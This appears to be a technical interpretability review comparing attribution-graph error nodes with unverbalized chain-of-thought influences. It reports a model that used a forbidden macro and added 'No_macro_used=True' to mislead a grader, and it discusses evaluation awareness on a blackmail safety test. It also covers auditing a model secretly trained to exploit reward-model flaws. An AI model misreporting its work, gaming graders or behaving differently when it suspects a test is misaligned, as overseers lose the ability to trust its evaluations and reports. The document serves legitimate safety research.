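A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the published example, it doesn't, and its reasoning never mentions that it might be in a test. However, the verbalizer described the scenario as feeling constructed to manipulate the model.

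To measure how often this happens, they generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response. A response counted as aware if a grading model found a reference to being evaluated in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where it wrote this in more than 5 percent of responses.

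A response counts as aware if even one description is flagged, so rare mistakes add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5 percent of responses would count as aware. The best evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale comes from 50 records of real coding work. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. Still, a rate just above 5 percent would be hard to distinguish from the 4 percent in these records.

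The measure also changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the conditions. In one experiment, it rose on all six evaluations when they added to the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, and fell on all six when they subtracted it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same each time, though several of the differences were within the noise.

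On the blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the model expressed in writing. The sample of 50 tokens often missed the sentence where the model stated its suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighboring tokens showed no sign of it. Applying the method to every token would take a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, which a long chain of thought can exceed.

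They also repeat a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbalizer described this as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's output contained no such reasoning.

None of this shows that the suspicion changed the models' responses, which it would have to do to count as an unverbalized influence in the sense used for hints. The evaluation counts don't test for such a change. The reward experiment does, but only in an artificial setting.

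### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the method on a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of such errors.

Claims in the descriptions about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important with another method. In the rigged-tool case, references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

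These checks work only for claims we can compare with the input text, so they can't show whether a model was thinking about a grader.

Despite its errors, the method can reveal information that is missing from the features. In one experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. A sparse autoencoder had features for some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no clear feature for the idea of reward-model flaws. The verbalizer's output for the same layer mentioned that idea explicitly.

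If the idea was in the activations but not in the features, at least part of it was presumably in the autoencoder's error. This would be another candidate for the table's bottom right cell. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have supplied the idea from its own knowledge instead of reading it from the activations.

### Identifying without explaining

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training criterion. They argue that a good reconstruction proves only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that the description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

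Some of the results support them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions and found that removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the topic did more harm than removing an unrelated false claim. A wrong chronicle title apparently still helps the reconstructor because it indicates that the topic is Korean history.

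The editing experiments answer part of the objection, since a description unrelated to the model's processing would be unlikely to help anyone change its behavior. Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments link the activation to the model's choice, but they point out that the activation could represent a belief about rewards, the wording of the instructions or just a tendency toward certain outputs. The edit would have the same effect in each case.

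They make a similar point about suspicion of being tested. The activations might track whether a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, without the model believing that it is being tested. The realism experiment can't rule this out. For example, one of its rewrites turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual request from someone in a lab, which removed both the exam format and the reason for suspicion.

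Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These covered similar subjects to safety tests, but the method found little sign of suspicion in them, so it isn't just reacting to dangerous topics. Researchers could also try real requests that look like exam questions, such as a student pasting in homework, to see whether the method is detecting the format of a test or the model's belief that it is being tested.

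## Whether the two remainders can be measured on one scale and bounded

An error share of 0.4 and a verbalization rate of 60 percent measure different things, though both seem to leave 40 percent unexplained. The first 40 percent is a share of the influence inside a graph, and the second is a share of answers.

### The measurements side by side

| | Error nodes | Unverbalized influences |
|---|---|---|
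| Unit | Share of influence in the graph | Share of answers |
| Denominator | All the influence that the graph traces to the output | The answers that a factor changed, or all the answers in the test |
| What researchers change | Nothing; the score comes from one run of the model | The prompt, by adding a hint or rewriting a detail |
| Scope | One output token | A whole answer, over many prompts |
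| Where judgment enters | Choosing the token and the transcoder, labeling features | Choosing the factors, deciding what counts as a mention |
| Known | Layer, token position and exact size | What the factor is |
| Unknown | What the error represents and what caused it | Where in the model or the text the factor acted, and what other factors there were |

The denominators are the hardest part to reconcile. Tokens and error nodes together always account for everything the graph traces, but hint tests have no such total. If a hint citing a professor's opinion changes 20 of 100 answers, the test doesn't show what else those 20 depended on, or what decided the other 80.

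Hint tests provide better evidence of causation, because researchers change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, while an error share is calculated from a single run. But error shares are more reproducible, because two people with the same transcoder and settings will compute the same value. Young found that verbalization rates depend heavily on the judging method.

The two remainders are also hard to compare because they differ in scope. Each attribution graph covers one token, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs. A plain average of their error shares would mean little, because the token where the argument shifts to aluminum matters far more to the answer than most others.

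### How a hidden source shapes the visible steps

Despite these differences, the two remainders have a similar structure. Suppose a feature for saying "B" gets half its input from an error node. Every step in the graph from that feature onward is labeled and makes sense, but half the reason the feature is active is missing. In the heat question, the remark that manufacturers make saucepans from aluminum leads naturally to the answer B, but the written reasoning doesn't explain why it mentions saucepans rather than electrical wiring, which would have favored copper.

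In both cases the visible steps are coherent because later ones do depend on earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues call a version of this problem chain-breaking. Similar features carry a concept through a per-layer transcoder, and if one is missing, nobody can trace the concept further back. Both remainders can also enter at many points. Every layer and token position has its own error vector, and Macar and colleagues found that a hint's effect usually built up over many sentences.

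The parallel has an important limit because a chain of thought, unlike a graph, doesn't mark its gaps. But it still helps identify which measurements correspond. The error share includes influence that starts in an error node and passes through labeled features, so its counterpart for text is the total effect of an unmentioned hint, including the part that works through the written reasoning. The direct effect, which Jia and colleagues treat as the mark of unfaithfulness, is too narrow because it corresponds to counting only the errors that feed straight into the output. In the small example graph with two error nodes, that would give 0.25 instead of the full error share of 0.625.

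### Why the error share is not an upper bound

The error share is exact inside the local replacement model, but even errors with a 5 percent share may have determined the answer.

Suppose a graph traces answer B's lead over answer C in logits. Some features add 9 to that lead, others subtract 9.5, and an error node adds 1, so B wins by 0.5. The absolute values of these contributions total 19.5, so the error node's share is about 5 percent, assuming the features receive no input from other error nodes. Without the error node's contribution, C would win by 0.5, and B's probability against C would fall from 62 to 38 percent.

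That calculation also assumes that everything else stays the same when the error is removed, which is unlikely in the real model. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested a similar assumption on small Pythia models. An attribution graph predicts the effect of an intervention as if the same features stayed active. The autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each position, such as 16 out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. On five public pairs of autoencoders, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases.

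Features that entered or left the top set accounted for most of the change. On the main pair, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li reduced this to 0.121 by adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and selecting the top features again.

Oddly, the improved version was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change. The entering and leaving features implied a larger change in the activations than the model actually made. Activations are the sum of the features' output and the error, so the error must have shifted to make up the difference. An error that moves during an experiment can't be treated as a constant when researchers want to know what the experiment will do. (These were autoencoders with a strict limit on active features, and the figures may differ for transcoders. In a pair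 without such a limit, features that switched on or off made up only 5 percent of the change.)

Deleting the error nodes doesn't give a usable bound either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.0014 to 46.96 when error nodes were removed on ten samples, and presents this as proof that they are necessary. But the near-perfect match with error nodes included is true by construction, and the second figure is so large that the altered model seems to have broken down. A divergence of 47 would result if the altered model gave the original's preferred token a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. That figure doesn't show how much the errors contributed to the answer under normal conditions.

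A true upper bound would require finding the plausible error values that change the answer most. A search can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it has found. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals in their parameter decomposition, the damage grew enormously the more they searched. Even a bound on the errors would not cover influence on the attention weights, which the graph leaves out.

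### What a hint test can rule out

A hint test gives a lower bound on influence, because if a hint changes answers more often than chance would, at least that much influence exists. The test can also give an upper bound, but only on the influence of the factor it tests.

If a factor changes the decision in a share r of cases, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs of prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper limit:

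r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 2,500 pairs, the size of the loan dataset that Arcuschin and colleagues used, the limit is about 0.12 percent. If the search tested 100 factors and none caused a flip, each limit would have to rise to about 0.30 percent for all 100 to hold at once with 95 percent confidence.

The pairs must also be independent. Gema and colleagues wrote their 5,000 prompts with cues from only 100 scenarios, so they calculate their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios. If all versions of a scenario always gave the same result, 5,000 prompts without a flip would count as only 100 independent tests, and the limit would be 3 percent instead of 0.06 percent.

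In practice, some answers flip by chance. Suppose 50 of the 2,500 pairs flip in each direction. The best estimate of the factor's net effect is then zero, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 points either way. This interval bounds only the net effect, so the factor could still have caused all 100 flips by helping some applicants and hurting others. Running identical prompts twice would show how many flips to expect when the factor doesn't change.

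The most serious problem is that limits on the effects of single factors don't limit their combined effect. Suppose answer C would lead answer B by 1.5 logits on the merits, and 20 incidental details of the prompt each add 0.1 logits to B. Together they add 2, so B wins by 0.5. Removing any one detail leaves B ahead by 0.4. If the model always gives its most likely answer, testing each detail separately would therefore show no flips, even though the details together decided the answer.

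Researchers could get around this by simultaneously changing everything the chain of thought doesn't cite. For a loan application, they could keep the income and debts the model gave as its reasons and replace every other field with values from other applications. If the decision almost never changed, the unmentioned fields couldn't have had much joint effect, at least with replacements like those. This would be much harder for a short question such as the one about heat, where almost any change to the wording might alter its meaning.

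### Weighting mentions by the size of the effect

A replacement score gives more weight to nodes with more influence, while a verbalization rate counts every changed answer equally, whether the hint shifted the probabilities slightly or greatly. Some researchers have tried to correct this equal weighting.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions. In one question, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. Describing a building in the text as "greyish" changed the model's answer from "neutral" (99.8 percent) to "entailment" (93.8 percent), and its explanation did not mention the word.

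The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. A measure introduced in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) prevents this by calculating

impact = ½ × sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities

score = correlation between impact and mention (1 if the explanation includes the word, 0 if not)

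A model that repeats every question mentions influential and irrelevant words equally often, so it gains nothing.

However, the correlation between whether an inserted word changes an answer and whether the explanation mentions it depends on how often inserted words change answers. Suppose explanations mention 75 percent of the words that change an answer and 10 percent of those that don't. With these rates fixed, the correlation is 0.66 if half the words change an answer, but 0.29 if only 2 percent do. On one of the three datasets, only 1.4 percent of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

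Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another score, F-AUROC. They ask for explanations of several lengths, from concise to comprehensive, and measure how well a word's being mentioned in them distinguishes influential words from irrelevant ones. A score of 0.5 means no separation. Larger models scored better than smaller ones in the same family. But these were common-sense tasks, which give little incentive to conceal an influence, and adding a random adjective is a poor substitute for adding a hint such as a professor's opinion.

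Dividing by all the examples instead can produce a high score just because few answers flip. One score in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) is 1 minus the share of all examples in which the answer flips and the explanation doesn't mention the change. If 2 percent of answers flip and the explanations never mention the change, the model still scores 0.98. For this reason, the paper also reports how often the explanation mentions the change when the answer flips.

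*Walk the Talk?*, by Matton and colleagues, correlates effects with mentions for concepts instead of single words. Another model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to change or remove each one. A concept's effect is the average KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after these edits. On 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

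A correlation isn't a share, though. A model that mentioned its three influences 1, 2 and 3 percent of the time, in proportion to their effects, would score a perfect 1 while leaving out almost everything. A closer counterpart to the replacement score would be

mentioned share = sum of (effect × mention rate) / sum of effects

Matton and colleagues publish the numbers needed to calculate this for one question. In it, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. The listed concepts are the men's tasks, the event and their wealth.

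| Model | Sum of effects | Mentioned share | Unmentioned effect | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 55% | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 4% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.09 | 22% | 0.07 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's answers depended mostly on wealth, which its explanations never gave as a reason. Claude's explanations mentioned a much smaller share of the influence on its answers than GPT-3.5's did, but they left less influence unmentioned in total because none of the concepts affected Claude's answers much. All three of Claude's effects are 0.03, which may be little more than noise. The share mentioned and the amount unmentioned therefore rank the models differently, as verbalization rates and adoption rates do for hints.

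Even this share has a less complete denominator than a replacement score, because it covers only the concepts that the other model listed. An influence missing from the list would lower neither number. When concepts interact, effects measured one at a time also don't sum to their combined effect. Like the simplest word-insertion score, the mentioned share would be higher for a model that listed every concept as a reason.

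### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

When a misleading hint changes a model's answer, the new answer is usually wrong, and some evidence suggests that explanations of a model's internals do worse on wrong answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits made of attention heads or connections in GPT-2 small, replacing everything else with average values. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

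Four circuits, one found by hand and three by automated methods, gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts GPT-2 got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of the prompts it got wrong. There are only two candidate names, so when a circuit disagreed with a wrong answer, it gave the correct name. These disagreements barely lower the average, because GPT-2 made only 884 mistakes in 100,000 prompts. The hand-found circuit reproduced 15.2 percent of those mistakes but agreed with GPT-2 on about 99 percent of prompts overall.

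Zhang and colleagues then added 63 combinations of attention head and token position to that circuit. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the mistakes, up from 14.2 percent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.3 percent of the mistakes.

Of the 137 recovered mistakes, 107 depended on the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant to the choice of name. In these cases, the circuit gave the correct name when the added heads received information about a snack instead of the original object, such as a bone. The object had therefore influenced the answer through heads that the original circuit left out.

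Part of the gap may arise because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are almost equally likely. On multiple-choice science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with 80.0 percent of the model's correct answers and 54.9 percent of its wrong ones. Agreement was only 46.7 percent among correct answers where the likelihoods were as close as they were for the wrong ones. On the name task, however, the gap remained after the same adjustment for closeness.

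These circuits contain no features or error nodes. An attribution graph always reproduces the model's mistakes, because its error nodes make the output match. If its features had the same weakness, the error share would be higher on wrong answers. The published replacement scores of about 0.6 come from prompts that the models completed correctly, so they may be too high for an answer that a professor's hint has changed.

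### Comparing the errors with and without the hint

A single graph can't show whether an error node carries information from the professor's hint, because error nodes have no incoming edges. Comparing the error across two runs of the model, one with the hint and one without, could show whether it does.

No published study seems to have done this. The graphs of Shen and colleagues and of *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* leave out error nodes. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs of a difference, but between a base model and a reasoning model rather than between two prompts. An experiment on the heat question could work like this:

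1. Put "A professor thinks the answer is B" before the question in one prompt and "A professor thinks the question is hard" in the other. If the two sentences have the same number of tokens, every later position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
2. Choose a chain of thought that the model wrote with the hint, that ends in B and that doesn't give the professor as a reason. Remove any statement of the final answer and put this text after both prompts.
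3. Run the model on both and record the error vectors at every layer and position.
4. Run the control prompt again with the error vectors from the hinted run in place of its own, and record the probability of B. Then do the reverse.

The difference between the two sets of errors is

e_hint − e_control = (y_hint − y_control) − (ŷ_hint − ŷ_control)

This is the part of the MLPs' response to the hint that the features fail to reproduce. Later layers may not respond to it, so its length alone would be weak evidence of its effect, and the swap in step 4 is essential. The features and attention weights should be free to change in response to the swapped errors. Adding the recorded difference at each layer could count the same effect twice, because an error in one layer also changes the errors in the next. Ameisen and colleagues warn of similar double counting when researchers steer cross-layer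 features.

Estimating the effect from gradients would take less compute, but *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that such estimates go wrong mainly because they miss how the rest of the network responds. Exact measurement takes only four runs per question, so it is practical.

In the earlier example of direct and indirect effects, the text written under the hint gave B a probability of 0.45 without the hint in the prompt and 0.85 with it. Suppose the swaps gave these results:

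| | Errors from the control run | Errors from the hinted run |
|---|---|---|
| Control prompt | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Hinted prompt | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Swapping in the hinted errors raises the probability of B by 0.10, and removing them lowers it by 0.15, so the errors would account for 0.10 to 0.15 of the 0.40 that the hint adds once the text is in place. The written explanation never gives the professor as a reason, so its remainder is the hint's total effect, which was 0.80 in that example. Both remainders would then be changes in the probability of the same answer, caused by the same hint.

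The two remainders still wouldn't include the same effects, because the hint also influenced the chain of thought. To include that influence, researchers could swap the errors on the prompt's tokens only, let the model write a new chain of thought, and repeat this 100 times to see how much more often it answers B.

Error vectors from another run might also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the hint. A good control would be to use errors from a prompt in which the professor recommends D. If those errors made D more likely and the original ones made B more likely, the errors, whose content is normally unknown, would evidently contain information about which option the professor chose.

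In tests by Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of changed answers, so finding 200 cases where it did not would require about 1,900 changed answers. If the swap's effect had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, 200 cases would be enough to estimate its average to within about 4 percentage points. An average near zero would put a limit on how much the errors could have contributed, but only for this hint, these questions and this transcoder.
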